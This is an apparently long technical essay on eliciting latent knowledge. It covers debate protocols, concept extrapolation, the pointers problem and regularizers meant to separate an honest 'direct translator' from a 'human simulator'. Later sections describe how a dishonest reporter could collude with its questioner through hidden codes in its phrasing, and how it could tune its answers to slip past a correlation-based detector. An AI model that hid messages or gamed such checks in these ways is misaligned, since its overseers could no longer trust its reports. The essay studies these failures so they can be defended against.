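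There may be no sharp line between a method that needs too much computation and one that cannot succeed. Splitting questions into parts can in principle answer extremely hard questions, but the assistants' abilities limit what a real system can do. In the worst case, proving that a method needs at most some enormous multiple of the predictor's computation may be about as hard as proving that it needs only ten times as much.

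### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

More computation won't help if the person still reaches the wrong conclusion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into many difficult subclaims, at least one of which is false. The opponent may know there is a flaw but be unable to find it.

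Suppose a debater claims that the camera is working and supports this with 100 statements about its components. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. An honest opponent who has to pick one statement to attack has a 99 percent chance of picking a true one, and so will usually lose. Amplification has a similar weakness, because someone might split a question into parts that the assistants don't know how to answer. You might have to check every part to tell the resulting wrong answer from one reached by splitting the question well.

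A person with a great deal of AI help could say that the camera was working when it wasn't. Training on that label would penalize the direct translator for giving the correct answer, which would undermine the use of such judgments as the standard.

In the 2025 protocol, one debater, the *prover*, breaks the claim into subclaims, and the other, the *estimator*, only assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

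In the camera example, the estimator can give each statement a probability of 99 percent without knowing which one is false. If the judge treats the statements as independent, the probability that all of them are true is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37,$$

so the argument no longer gives good reason to believe that the camera works. The prover can't reliably improve on any of the estimates either, because it doesn't know where the flaw is.

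According to the paper, an honest estimator can win against any incorrect argument from a dishonest prover. An honest prover can establish a true claim only if the argument is also *stable*, meaning roughly that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. Without stability, the protocol may not be useful but should still be safe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that, under stability assumptions, honest debaters can win with computation comparable to that of their dishonest opponents. It also cites theoretical work in which a judge with limited resources checks a complex claim with much less effort than working out the answer would take.

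If trained models behaved as the theory requires, an owner could reject any plan unless the prover established that the diamond would be safe. The owner would reject some good plans but avoid accepting bad arguments. However, the prover might never be able to establish some facts. For example, if a protein's shape depends on thousands of weak regularities that nearly cancel out, a correct argument about it could easily be unstable.

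These results weaken the claim that help must take a lot of computation, but only for the judge. They compare one debater's computation with the other's, and don't show that either debater can learn what the predictor knows using a competitive amount of computation. If neither has learned about the transistor flaw, the honest debater has no reason to mention it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* also notes that existing arguments that success in debate implies honesty need further assumptions about training and deployment.

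Experiments suggest that the judge's ability matters too. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer with no opponent. On problems in code, logic and math, debate did better than consultancy when the judge was above a certain level of capability. The pairs for which debate did better included Claude Opus 4.6 as debater with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. This is encouraging, but the judges were AI models, and Opus 4.5 is much closer in ability to Opus 4.6 than a person would be to a predictor that exploits unknown physics.

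### Extending a concept from a finite set of labels

If people could stop labeling at some point and an automatic method could safely extend their concept to cases they can't judge, the method would arguably be suspiciously powerful. A limited set of factual labels would then seem to determine much more than people put into it.

The argument begins with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and an easy set of cases in which people always answer correctly. It assumes that an automatic method can use those answers to find a reporter with two properties:

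- **Conservative:** whenever the reporter says yes, the true answer is yes. It may say no by mistake.
- **Helpful:** it says yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

A reporter with both properties supplies at least one new correct label. People can add its new "yes" cases to the training data and run the method again. Let $Y$ be all the cases where the true answer is yes, $E_k$ the cases with known answers after $k$ rounds, and $R_k$ the cases where the next reporter says yes. Then

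$$R_k\subseteq Y,\qquad R_k\not\subseteq E_k,\qquad E_{k+1}=E_k\cup R_k.$$

Each round adds to the known cases without introducing an error. A round may require a new predictor, perhaps trained on different sensor data, whose internal computation distinguishes another "yes" case. If people can always find such a predictor as long as "yes" cases remain, the process can stop only when it has covered them all. Anything that safely generalizes by one case would then seem able to generalize very far.

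However, how people extend a concept to unfamiliar cases often depends on what they care about. For example, the organizers of a paragliding event might distinguish licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and then a very experienced pilot from another country arrives without a local license. The organizers could reasonably change their categories in several ways, and they would choose one that suits the purpose of the event.

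In a stranger example, a robot surgeon rearranges a pet dog's body into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs all work, but the dog starves because it cannot digest any food on Earth. Its owner would not want a reporter to call the dog healthy, but would probably still count a mirror-image diamond as the same diamond. Moving or rotating either one makes no difference. If the people who supplied the labels had never heard of mirror-image molecules, the method could hardly have learned from their labels to treat the dog and the diamond differently.

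So a method that extended "healthy" correctly in every case would need a lot of information about what people value. It would also seem able to extend moral concepts to situations that nobody had considered. But people deliberately gave it only factual labels, so it's unclear where the information about their values would come from. Stopping the method before a case becomes too unfamiliar doesn't obviously solve this, because deciding when to stop would require information about which changes people would consider important.

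One reply is that cases like this should never have been included. The argument began with questions that have objective answers, and it assumes that people can always find a suitable predictor, which is a stronger assumption when the set of cases is larger. If the set includes cases in which the meaning of "healthy" is in doubt, there was already good reason to reject that assumption, and the puzzling conclusion would come from assuming too much at the start.

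A reporter could also classify a case as ambiguous. A system planning how to protect the diamond doesn't need a yes-or-no answer for every possible arrangement of atoms, as long as it can find plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. Many cases seem unambiguous even though people cannot label them, including the one where a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture on the camera. The process might extend the labels to those cases and then stop.

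These replies work well for the vault, where the worrying cases are hard to see but easy to describe. They work less well for the dog, because its owner would not know that "healthy" was ambiguous until somebody explained the problem with food. A reporter that declined to answer in such cases would need a way to recognize them.

The argument also doesn't prove that automatic extension is impossible. A process that adds cases in every round may never reach them all. For example, if each round adds half as large a share of all cases as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first round's share. The argument also requires every round to be perfectly safe. If each round has a 1 percent chance of introducing a wrong "yes", the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is only about 37 percent, and after the first mistake the training data no longer meet the condition that the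 safety guarantee depends on.

Amplified judgment has an advantage because people still decide how to extend their concepts. If an assistant tells the owner that the mirror-image dog will starve, the owner can say that this is not what "healthy" means, and so supply the missing information about values. The assistant still has to pick out that fact from the millions it could report about the operation, which requires some idea of what would change the owner's mind.

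## Using the model's own model of people

The assistant could more easily pick one fact about the mirror-image dog out of millions if it could predict what the owner cares about. A strong predictor may already be able to do that. If its training data include people, it has to predict what they will say and do, which it could hardly do without learning a lot about how they use words such as "healthy" and "diamond". So developers may only have to find human concepts in what the predictor has learned about people, rather than explain those concepts to it.

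### What a person would say, believe and mean

Suppose the vault has a guard, and the predictor models him accurately. To find out whether the diamond is on the pedestal, you could use that model to predict what the guard would say or what he would believe. You could also look for the *concept*, the condition in the world that makes his belief true.

A guard who has taken a bribe may know that the diamond is gone but say that it is there. A reporter that gives the guard's belief instead of what he says avoids repeating the lie. But if a thief has tampered with the camera well enough to fool the guard, his belief is also wrong, and the reporter can only answer correctly by using the model's concept of the diamond being there.

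In the notation used for the two reporters, the guard's belief is $q(H(a,v(s)))$, the human simulator's answer, and the concept gives $q(T(s))$, the direct translator's answer. His words come from a further step, in which he decides what to tell you. A reporter that reads either his words or his belief from the predictor is therefore a human simulator, however accurate the model of the guard is.

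People have already rewarded a machine for making them believe something false. In *Goodhart*, an essay on how AI systems could learn human values, Charlie Steiner recalls a well-known case in which people were training a robot to pick up a ball. The robot put its hand between the ball and the camera, and they believed it had picked up the ball.

A better model of people would not have helped. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* argues that if a system uses even a perfect model of people to evaluate options and picks the highest-rated one, it finds whatever looks best to people, which may not be what is best.

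You could try to find the concept by asking the modeled guard about imaginary cases. For example, you could ask whether the diamond would be on the pedestal if someone took it and hung a photograph of it over the lens, and he would say no. Christiano and colleagues treat a model as understanding words if it can predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical question that uses them.

But to use the guard's answers, somebody has to describe the current situation to him. If the description is the predicted footage, he can only judge by appearances. If it is an accurate account in words of what the predictor has worked out, somebody has already translated the predictor's state into human concepts. We can use the model of the guard to learn which descriptions count as theft, but not which description fits the predictor's state.

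### Which facts a narrow question has to capture

The cases of the miasma and the replaced chair show how far belief and concept can come apart.

| What happened | What people would say and believe | Does their concept apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A virus made ten party guests ill | Miasma was present | Yes, roughly |
| Someone poisoned the ten guests | Miasma was present | No |
| Nobody touched the chair | It is the same chair | Yes |
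| Someone secretly swapped the chair for an identical one | It is the same chair | No |

The theory of miasma is wrong about almost everything, and the poisoner matches the pattern it describes only by coincidence.

People's theory of the chair is sound, and the question is how much of it a reporter has to preserve. People use "it is the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks almost identical to the one at 7:05. If someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, it would be debatable whether the result was "the same chair", but it would still be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. The ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks over many years, looks the same for a third reason, which is that people who repair a ship usually choose parts like the old ones. Christiano and colleagues don't much mind what a reporter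 calls the ship, as long as it doesn't confuse these explanations.

They apply the same test to the question they care about most, which is why predicted footage shows people living normal, happy lives. The expected explanation is that the AI kept those people safe and that working cameras recorded them. But there are others:

- the data may not come from the camera at all;
- the camera may be pointing at a moving picture;
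- the figures may be machines built to look human, or actors pretending to be happy;
- tiny computers may control some of the people's neurons.

In each of these cases, the footage could have shown almost anything, and it looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. A reporter has to distinguish the expected explanation from all the others, but it doesn't have to describe what actually happened, which might involve technology that people have never heard of. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance", because that answer at least rules out the expected explanation.

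The standard allows some strange answers. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines have altered the electric field around one of his neurons. People expect such a choice to be random, so the standard allows a reporter to answer "randomness". But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people assume that he knows it. If the word actually came from a machine that has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that he learned the answer in school.

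Questions about an object's history can also help when it's unclear how to label it. If a machine assembles a strawberry atom by atom, it may not be clear whether the result is "really" a strawberry. But you can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on, until you reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. For an object assembled from scratch, the answer to the first question is no.

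All of this assumes that the predictor knows the relevant facts. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows, but they list signs that together would be strong evidence that it knows something. For hidden tampering, one sign would be a feature of the predictor's computation that reliably correlates with tampering and helps it predict correctly. Another would be that its prediction would have been much worse without the tampering. Neither sign involves the predictor's model of people, so the evidence that it knows about the tampering may be in a quite different part of the network from its knowledge of the word "tampering".

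### The pointers problem

Wentworth had described the task of connecting the two some years before his work on natural latents, in *The Pointers Problem*. He represents a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world. The model has variables $X$, and the person chooses actions to maximize expected utility,

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid \text{action}],$$

where $u$ measures how good a state of the world is. Most of the variables are latent. People see light and hear sound, and from these they infer trees, cars and the moods of other people.

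The expectation is the person's estimate of how good things are, but $u$ depends on how things actually are. People want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. People can even care about someone they will never meet and know nothing about.

The inputs to $u$ are variables in the person's model, so an AI with a different model can't evaluate $u$ until it knows which of its variables, or functions of them, correspond to the person's. Wentworth asks how to find this correspondence and what it would mean for one to be correct. If the AI adopts the person's model instead, it inherits the person's mistakes and may predict badly.

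Some variables in a person's model of the world correspond to nothing real. A person may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but there is no fact about ghosts for an AI to look up. The concept of a tree clearly does correspond to something, because even a system with a very different model of the world could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one tells you about the next. Diamonds seem to be like trees in this respect, which is one reason to ask narrow questions about diamonds rather than ghosts.

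Wentworth gives an example of an AI that learns from a person's estimates alone. It shows the person pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in a country that few people pay attention to. The person gives a low rank to the worlds whose pictures happen to include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killing in the others. The AI could conclude that this person objects to genocide only when it gets into the news.

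He also observes that people act on their estimates, so their behavior can't reveal how those estimates differ from the truth. This weakens the hope that a good predictor of people must have worked out what they mean. A predictor could predict everything the guard will ever say or do without connecting his idea of theft to a theft he will never detect.

The guard's behavior gives some indirect evidence, because people correct themselves. If he finds a photograph taped over the lens, he will say that the diamond was already missing yesterday, even though he believed then that it was there. To predict this remark, the predictor has to represent that his word "diamond" refers to something other than the picture on his screen. But people correct themselves only about tricks they eventually discover. Generalizing from those to tricks they never discover is the same problem that a reporter faces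 in generalizing from easy cases to hard ones.

### Why the labels point back at the person

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how this goes wrong in training. User1 puts objects on a pedestal, and User2 looks at each one and presses a button if they think it is a strawberry. The labels therefore come at the end of a causal chain that runs from a strawberry farm through the fruit on the pedestal to User2's eyes, judgment and hand. The users want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but they can only point to it through User2's opinion and the button.

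The links of this chain include the concept, the belief and the statement, in that order. The links closest to the button predict it best. Suppose there are 1,000 objects, that User2 mistakes ten plastic strawberries for real ones, and that on two other occasions User2's finger slips. With these invented numbers, the possible rules would score as follows:

| Rule the AI could learn | Labels it gets right |
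|---|---|
| A strawberry is on the pedestal | 988 |
| User2 believes that a strawberry is on the pedestal | 998 |
| User2 presses the button | 1,000 |

An AI too weak to model User2 may settle on the first rule and be right nearly all the time, but an AI that can model User2 has a reason to prefer the others. Christiano and colleagues read Yudkowsky as tentatively optimistic about solving this problem for machine learning at the time, but as expecting trouble with sufficiently powerful systems, because the best possible classifier of the labels would always model User2.

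Without User2's mistakes, all three rules would reach 1,000, and Christiano and colleagues concentrate on this tie. They see this focus as a different guess about which part of the same problem to work on first.

### Reusing the predictor's knowledge of people

Their examples use a human simulator that contains a complete account of how people reason. If the predictor already has a good model of people, the reporter could use that model instead of building one, and almost certainly would if the two were trained together. This makes simulation much easier.

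Suppose that describing human reasoning from scratch takes 5,000 bits, but locating the model of people inside the predictor and reading out its answer takes only 50. A regularizer that favors short reporters would then select the human simulator over any translation longer than 50 bits. If the developers prevented the human simulator from reusing the predictor's model of people, the regularizer would select translations of up to 5,000 bits. This would help with a predictor whose concepts are close to ours. But if translation takes 10,000 bits, the human simulator is shorter even without reuse.

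When Christiano first wrote about training models to answer honestly instead of predicting human answers, he had in mind a reporter that reuses the predictor's model of people. The 2021 report gives this case less weight because a reporter prevented from reusing that model could still learn its own, and a method that prevents both would have to rely on something other than simplicity. A reporter that simulates people with its own model is also the more general threat, because it could arise even with a predictor that has never seen data about people, such as one trained only on voltages.

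Christiano and colleagues doubt that a model of people inside the predictor would favor the direct translator. Both reporters have to describe how people answer questions, so both benefit equally if the predictor already contains that description. The comparison between them still depends on the rest of the predictor. They expect attempts to exploit the overlap to amount to "treading water".

They draw one practical warning from it. A reporter that shares the predictor's machinery may need far fewer labeled examples, which developers would normally welcome because a small set of labels is easier to keep free of mistakes. But the reporter may need fewer examples because it reuses the predictor's model of people, in which case it would be a human simulator. An honest reporter may therefore need a lot of data.

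### Making the predictor think through a simulated person

A more ambitious idea is to make translation useful for prediction. If the predictor could predict better by using a simulated person for part of the work, it would have to put its information into a form the person can use.

One design assumes that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, and that developers have a perfect simulation of the net belonging to the person who labels the training data. The predictor sees the first part of a video and a sequence of actions, and has a fixed number of steps, $n$, in which to work out what the camera will show. It must spend a fraction $p$ of them inside the human net:

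1. The predictor thinks in its own terms for $n(1-p)/2$ steps.
2. An encoder writes the result into the human net, which reasons for $pn$ steps.
3. A decoder turns the human net's conclusions back into the predictor's terms.
4. The predictor thinks for the remaining $n(1-p)/2$ steps and predicts the footage.
5. The encoder writes the predictor's final state into the human net, and a reporter answers questions from there.

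With 300 steps and $p=1/3$, each stretch of thinking lasts 100 steps. The human net stays fixed while everything else trains together.

If the encoder translates accurately, then in the training cases, where people understand what happened, the simulated person ends up with much the same beliefs as the real person who wrote the labels. The reporter therefore only has to learn which parts of the human net to read for each question. When the predictor represents that the diamond is gone, the simulated person believes this too, and the reporter outputs that answer.

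The approach therefore depends on what the encoder does. It could act as a human simulator by giving the human net the predicted footage, from which the net would draw the conclusions a person would. But this would waste the steps run in the human net, and the predictions would get worse. The encoder could also help with prediction halfway through, then switch to simulating an observer at the end, when the questions are asked. To prevent that, developers could randomly vary $p$ and the moment of the handover, and let the human net keep running for a while before the reporter reads it. The encoder would then have no information about whether its output would be used for a prediction or an answer.

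Varying $p$ from 0 to 1 has other benefits. When $p$ is close to 1, the predictor has to rely on the human net, even if it could predict the footage perfectly without it. After training, developers could set $p$ to 0, so that the predictor does all its computation in its own representations and translates only its final state. The design would then reduce performance very little, unless the predictor had learned to use simpler representations to make translation easier.

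None of this rules out an encoder that accurately computes what a set of imaginary extra cameras would show and gives that footage to the human net. In the training cases, the footage gives the simulated person an accurate idea of the situation, so the person's thinking is about as useful as it would be after a real translation. But some plans would fool the imaginary cameras too. If the diamond were a convincing fake, the predictor would have inferred this, but the simulated person would see a diamond from every angle and believe it was real. This defeats the design, because the encoder gets good predictions and correct training answers without translating.

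The encoder could misuse the human net in other ways. It might set the few variables covered by the training questions to the right values and use the rest to store its own calculations. The advantage of this over translation grows with the size of the predictor, because translation takes more computation while simulating a person takes the same amount. The encoder might also misinform the simulated person if that improves the person's predictions, as you might tell a friend who is always late that dinner starts half an hour early. Or it might translate only situations that people could have understood anyway, which training would not penalize if all the training cases were of that kind.

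### Letting the predictor see only answers

In a stricter design, a reporter looks at the observations and answers questions in ordinary language, and a second component must predict the rest of the video from those answers alone. The second component learns which questions to ask through reinforcement learning, rewarded according to how good its predictions are. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, which should keep its language close to theirs.

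The human simulator should do badly here, because it reports only what a human observer would believe. Suppose a thief uses a trick that no human would notice but that makes the picture freeze an hour later. A direct translator could answer that something is wrong with the camera, and the second component could use that answer to predict the frozen picture. Given the human simulator's answers, the second component would predict that the video continues as normal. Honest answers should therefore produce better predictions, as long as the training data include enough situations where prediction requires more understanding than humans have.

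The reporter and the component that questions it can collude. The questioning component could ask for the original observations and do all the reasoning itself, while the reporter answered every other question as a human simulator would. Or the answers could carry a hidden code. If the reporter has two equally natural ways to phrase each of 10,000 answers, its choices can transmit 10,000 bits that no reader would notice. When people don't know the answer to a question, the reporter can also transmit information by answering yes or no as the code requires.

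Developers could penalize long answers, unnecessary variation, and questions or answers that another network can tell apart from human ones. These penalties would discourage the obvious codes, but a subtler code could use the variation they still allow. Limiting length might also make the predictions worse, though not by much if a short summary in everyday terms, such as whether the diamond is in the room, were enough to predict the footage well.

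That is a large assumption if the predictor's concepts differ from ours. The people in the Game of Life example know that an Active region emits a D on 2 percent of steps, but no answer in their terms can specify which steps. A reporter that encodes this information in its phrasing would score better than one that answers honestly and leaves it out. So the incentive to invent a code is strongest when human concepts are a poor basis for prediction.

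Both designs also reward information only for its effect on predicted footage. If a trick leaves a perfect and permanent picture of the diamond on the screen, knowing that something controls the picture helps predict later frames, but knowing where the diamond went does not. Training would then give some support to honest answers about the camera but very little to honest answers about the diamond.

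### Modeling people as they want to be modeled

The search for the concept assumes that there is a fact about what people mean. Steiner denies that there is a similar fact about what people value. In *Goodhart*, he argues that even if you knew the exact state of a person's brain, you could explain their behavior with several different sets of desires. To infer what people want, you first have to choose a way of modeling them and their surroundings, and several ways may be acceptable.

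The essay takes its title from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what you care about once you optimize for it. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of trash they bring in, the dolphins may learn to tear the trash into smaller pieces. Steiner thinks that inferred values can only differ from other inferred values, whereas people usually apply the law to AI by imagining a set of true values that the AI's version only approximates. He would have the AI choose among models of people by learning how people want to be modeled, which he calls learning their *meta-preferences*. He wants the AI to avoid modeling people in ways they would object to, settling conflicts between models in ways they would dislike, and pushing the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to say that people have preferences.

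This changes little for the diamond. In any sensible model of the owner, the owner wants to keep the real stone and cares about the picture only as evidence about it. The proposal matters more for the mirror-image dog, where reasonable models of what the owner means by "healthy" might differ. Steiner sees no clear boundary between the two kinds of case. He argues that difficult translations of the kind the Alignment Research Center wants also require learning how people like things explained to them, so researchers working on translation have to solve many of the same problems as those working on values.

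A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* reached a similar view, and argued that nobody should impose a general rule for matching one model to another. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and its owner does not, the AI could have the owner's values right and still make plans that the owner has good reason to distrust. It should therefore learn which assumptions people would endorse after reflection, as well as what they value. This is close to the role of the human prior in imitative generalization. People have also sometimes found out that something they cared about doesn't exist, and the AI could learn how they would want it to handle cases like the ghosts.

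This has some merit, because "answer from the facts, not from what I would believe" is a wish about how to be modeled, and almost everyone would express it if asked. A system that had learned this wish would know that people do not want a human simulator, but it would not know which of its own variables to answer from. Steiner lists this as an unsolved problem, which he frames as how an AI can represent human preferences so that they can be compared across ontologies. Another problem on his list is how to find the parts of a large world model that represent people as having aims. The evidence about people's meta-preferences also consists of things they say and do, so a system could learn to predict how people would describe their wishes without being guided by those wishes. Steiner accepts that his proposal is self-referential in this way and doesn't consider it a flaw.

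### Leaving the judgment to later selves

A good answer about the diamond doesn't settle what an AI should do with the rest of the world. Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid defining words like "good" by using *indirect normativity*, which specifies a goal through the conclusions that some process would reach.

Their process starts with a person today, who picks the possible version of themselves tomorrow that they would most trust to decide on their behalf. For example, if tomorrow's self would be safe and fed if the AI locks the door, but would have missed a meal if it doesn't, the person picks the safe and fed self. That later self chooses a successor in the same way, and so on through a very long chain. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would approve of. Anyone in the chain may also choose somebody else, for example if they are about to die or think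 that another person would decide more wisely.

The AI mostly has to keep people safe, gather resources for them, and wait until they know what they want. It doesn't have to predict in detail what these distant people will conclude. This means only narrow questions need fixed meanings: whether tomorrow's self has had food, whether anyone has harmed them, and whether they are the person they appear to be. If it ever becomes debatable whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and the AI should have avoided that future.

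The scheme needs the predictor's model of people because the later judgments are predictions of what somebody would say. It is right to use a person's predicted words here, provided that an honest reporter has established that the person is real and unharmed. If the reporter is a human simulator, the first choice might be a contented-looking actor or machine, and every later judgment would come from whoever arranged the deception.

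Small mistakes could also add up. If each day's choice had a one in 10,000 chance of sending the process somewhere bad, the risk over ten years would be about 31 percent. Christiano and colleagues reply that people run the same risk in ordinary life, since their daily choices affect who they become, and that anyone who wants to change slowly and cautiously still could.

Manipulation is a harder problem because narrow questions can miss it. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make as many paperclips as possible shows you a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your life to them. Nobody harmed you, and nothing in those five years looked wrong. Christiano and colleagues would have the AI also consider the futures in which you saw other advertisements. All of these futures, including the one devoted to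 paperclips, look equally good to you today, but in nearly all of them you have no special interest in paperclips. The AI can therefore disregard the unusual future without knowing how the advertisement worked.

The AI might find it easier to change people to be easily pleased than to serve them well. The people who judge a possible future should therefore not be the ones living in it, so that the AI gains nothing by manipulating that future's inhabitants.

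Comparing many futures can also mislead. If most gas mixtures people could breathe would slowly drive them mad, ordinary air would be the exception, and madness would look like the normal result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues would correct for this by favoring the conditions people are adapted to. The comparison also requires the predictor to answer questions about what rival systems might have done but didn't. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem even with a reporter that answers every narrow question honestly.

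## What could separate translation from imitation of human answers

An AI that leaves the hard judgments to people's later selves still needs a reporter that can distinguish those people from actors. Training one on approved answers runs into a general problem. Suppose the whole standard is a list $A$ of situations, questions and approved answers, and a reporter $r$ passes if

$$r(q,s)=a\quad\text{for every }(q,s,a)\in A.$$

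A reporter that predicts which answer people would approve and gives it will fit the labeled examples, however many there are. Better labels don't change this, because a reporter can imitate whoever supplies them. To favor the direct translator, developers have to use something besides the labeled examples, such as how the reporter computes its answers or whether its answers about different situations are consistent.

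### Interpretations that make every answer true

You might try to rule out imitation by requiring a dictionary that links each human word to something in the predictor, and under which the reporter's answers are true. In *Models and Reality* (1980), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a requirement like this doesn't settle what words refer to. He used model theory, the branch of logic that studies how sentences can be true under different interpretations.

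A simple version of the argument shuffles the objects. Let the dictionary $I$ assign an object to each name $n$ and a set of pairs to each relation $R$. Let $\pi$ be any rearrangement of the objects, and define a new dictionary:

$$I_\pi(n)=\pi(I(n)),\qquad I_\pi(R)=\{(\pi(x),\pi(y)):(x,y)\in I(R)\}.$$

Two interpretations of a language can make the same sentences true even though they assign different referents to its words. For example, "diamond" could refer to an egg and "pedestal" to its carton, as long as "is on" refers to an odd relation that holds between the egg and the carton exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal.

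That dictionary is strange but still gives the right answers, which not every dictionary does. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation, and you can build such an interpretation from almost any objects if you have enough of them. So a reporter could work out what a person would say about a tampered vault and then choose meanings that make those statements true, for example by letting "diamond" refer to the picture on the screen. It would technically be a translator, but it would give the human simulator's answers.

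One reply to Putnam is that a word refers to whatever causes our use of it in the right way. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, since the word "causes" needs an interpretation too. David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), replied that the constraint limits which interpretations are correct and is not another sentence in the theory. He held that only some ways of grouping things reflect real similarities, and that a correct interpretation makes most of what we say true while assigning our words to these natural groups as far as possible. Diamonds are a fairly natural group, but "diamonds when the camera works, and pictures of diamonds when it doesn't" is not.

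A reporter can satisfy extra labels under the wrong interpretation, just as it could satisfy extra theory. A penalty on the reporter's internal workings is more like Lewis's naturalness constraint, but developers would need a way to measure naturalness, whereas Lewis only needed it to exist. The obvious substitute is brevity, but the human simulator can have a shorter description than the direct translator.

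### Penalties on the reporter's workings

Christiano and colleagues try adding a penalty $R$ to the usual training loss:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{error on labeled answers}+\lambda R(\text{reporter}).$$

With perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator both have zero error, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. The difficulty is finding a penalty that is lower for the direct translator.

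Penalizing complexity seems promising because the human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while the direct translator only needs a rule for finding each concept in the predictor. The advantage should be largest for a reporter that answers only one kind of question, such as how many people are in a room, because the direct translator then needs only a few rules and the human simulator still needs the whole model. But the rules can become more complex than the human model, as they did in the Game of Life. To count people, a reporter might have to work up from fields to atoms, then to molecules and solid objects.

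Penalizing computation has a similar appeal, because the human simulator has to infer a person's whole view of the scene to answer one question, while the direct translator might only have to look up the answer. But in a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, looking it up could require combining a great many of them. The direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, which could give it a lasting advantage if the training questions required difficult inference. However, some difficult questions are beyond both reporters. If the video shows an encrypted message, neither may be able to decrypt it. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones, and leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could make the penalty work.

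The next penalty uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the final video last, so relying on the video is a sign of a bad reporter. Developers could penalize the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips long after the theft. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator also needs the later computation of whether the screen rips. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. When he tampers, it is still unclear whether he will take the diamond, but it is already clear that people won't believe he did. A reporter that answers "safe" using only the computation up to that point gets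 a smaller penalty than one that also uses the later computation of whether he takes the diamond.

The fourth penalty would apply to reporters that work with many different predictors. The direct translator might check for a diamond by testing whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce gibberish with another predictor. The human simulator only has to find the video, so it works with many predictors. But it could avoid the penalty by memorizing its own predictor, spot-checking for changes, and outputting nonsense if it finds any. Memorizing the predictor is easy if it has a short description, and even a physics simulation with an enormous number of variables can have one if it follows a few simple laws.

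### Comparing answers across situations

These penalties all judge the reporter one question at a time, but developers could also look for patterns in its answers to many questions. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical situations but is visible in only one. If the reporter mentions the tampering only where it is visible, it is probably simulating a person. It might also be hard for a reporter to keep made-up answers consistent when it can't predict which ones developers will compare. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the result in complexity theory that a weak verifier can check much harder claims by questioning two provers than by questioning one, provided the two can't communicate to coordinate their answers.

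They work out one such test with numbers. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping him and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans have an innocent-looking property, X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. This can corrupt nearby memory, which is a first step toward corrupting the camera. The predictor models this and gives tampering a probability of 49 percent when X is present. A person can notice X but doesn't see why it matters, and still gives tampering 1 percent. Both give a successful defense a probability of 1 percent.

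The predictor treats tampering and a successful defense as independent, so the probability it assigns to both is $0.49\times0.01$, or about 0.5 percent. The direct translator reports these probabilities.

The human simulator starts from the predicted video, in which the diamond looks safe about half the time when X is present. Tampering and a successful defense seem equally likely to a person, so they are equally good explanations for a reassuring picture, and the human simulator divides the cases between them. It rarely reports both, because one is enough to explain what the camera shows. If you ask each reporter about many situations with X and count the answers, you get:

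| What the reporter says happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 48.5% | 24.6% |
| A successful defense only | 0.5% | 24.6% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Neither | 50.5% | 50.5% |

The human simulator reports tampering in about 25 percent of cases and a successful defense in about 25 percent. If the two answers were independent, it would report both about 6 percent of the time, but it does so only 0.25 percent of the time. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 percent, the proportion among cases where the diamond looks safe.) The human simulator's answers are strongly anticorrelated, while the direct translator's are independent. The anticorrelation comes from using one model to predict the video and another to explain it.

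Penalizing anticorrelation in cases like this would favor the direct translator. But if X made the diamond look safe *less* often than a person expected, the human simulator's answers would be positively correlated instead. So developers have to compare the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe with the person's before deciding which correlation to penalize.

A dishonest reporter could make the same comparison. It would start with the human simulator's answers, look for pairs of claims whose correlation would give it away, and adjust its answers to remove that correlation. In this example, it could report both tampering and a successful defense in about 17 percent of the cases where the diamond looks safe, and only one of the two in the rest, split evenly. The claims would then be independent, and every picture of a safe diamond would still have an explanation. But the reporter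 would report a successful defense in 29 percent of cases with X, while the predictor's figure is 1 percent.

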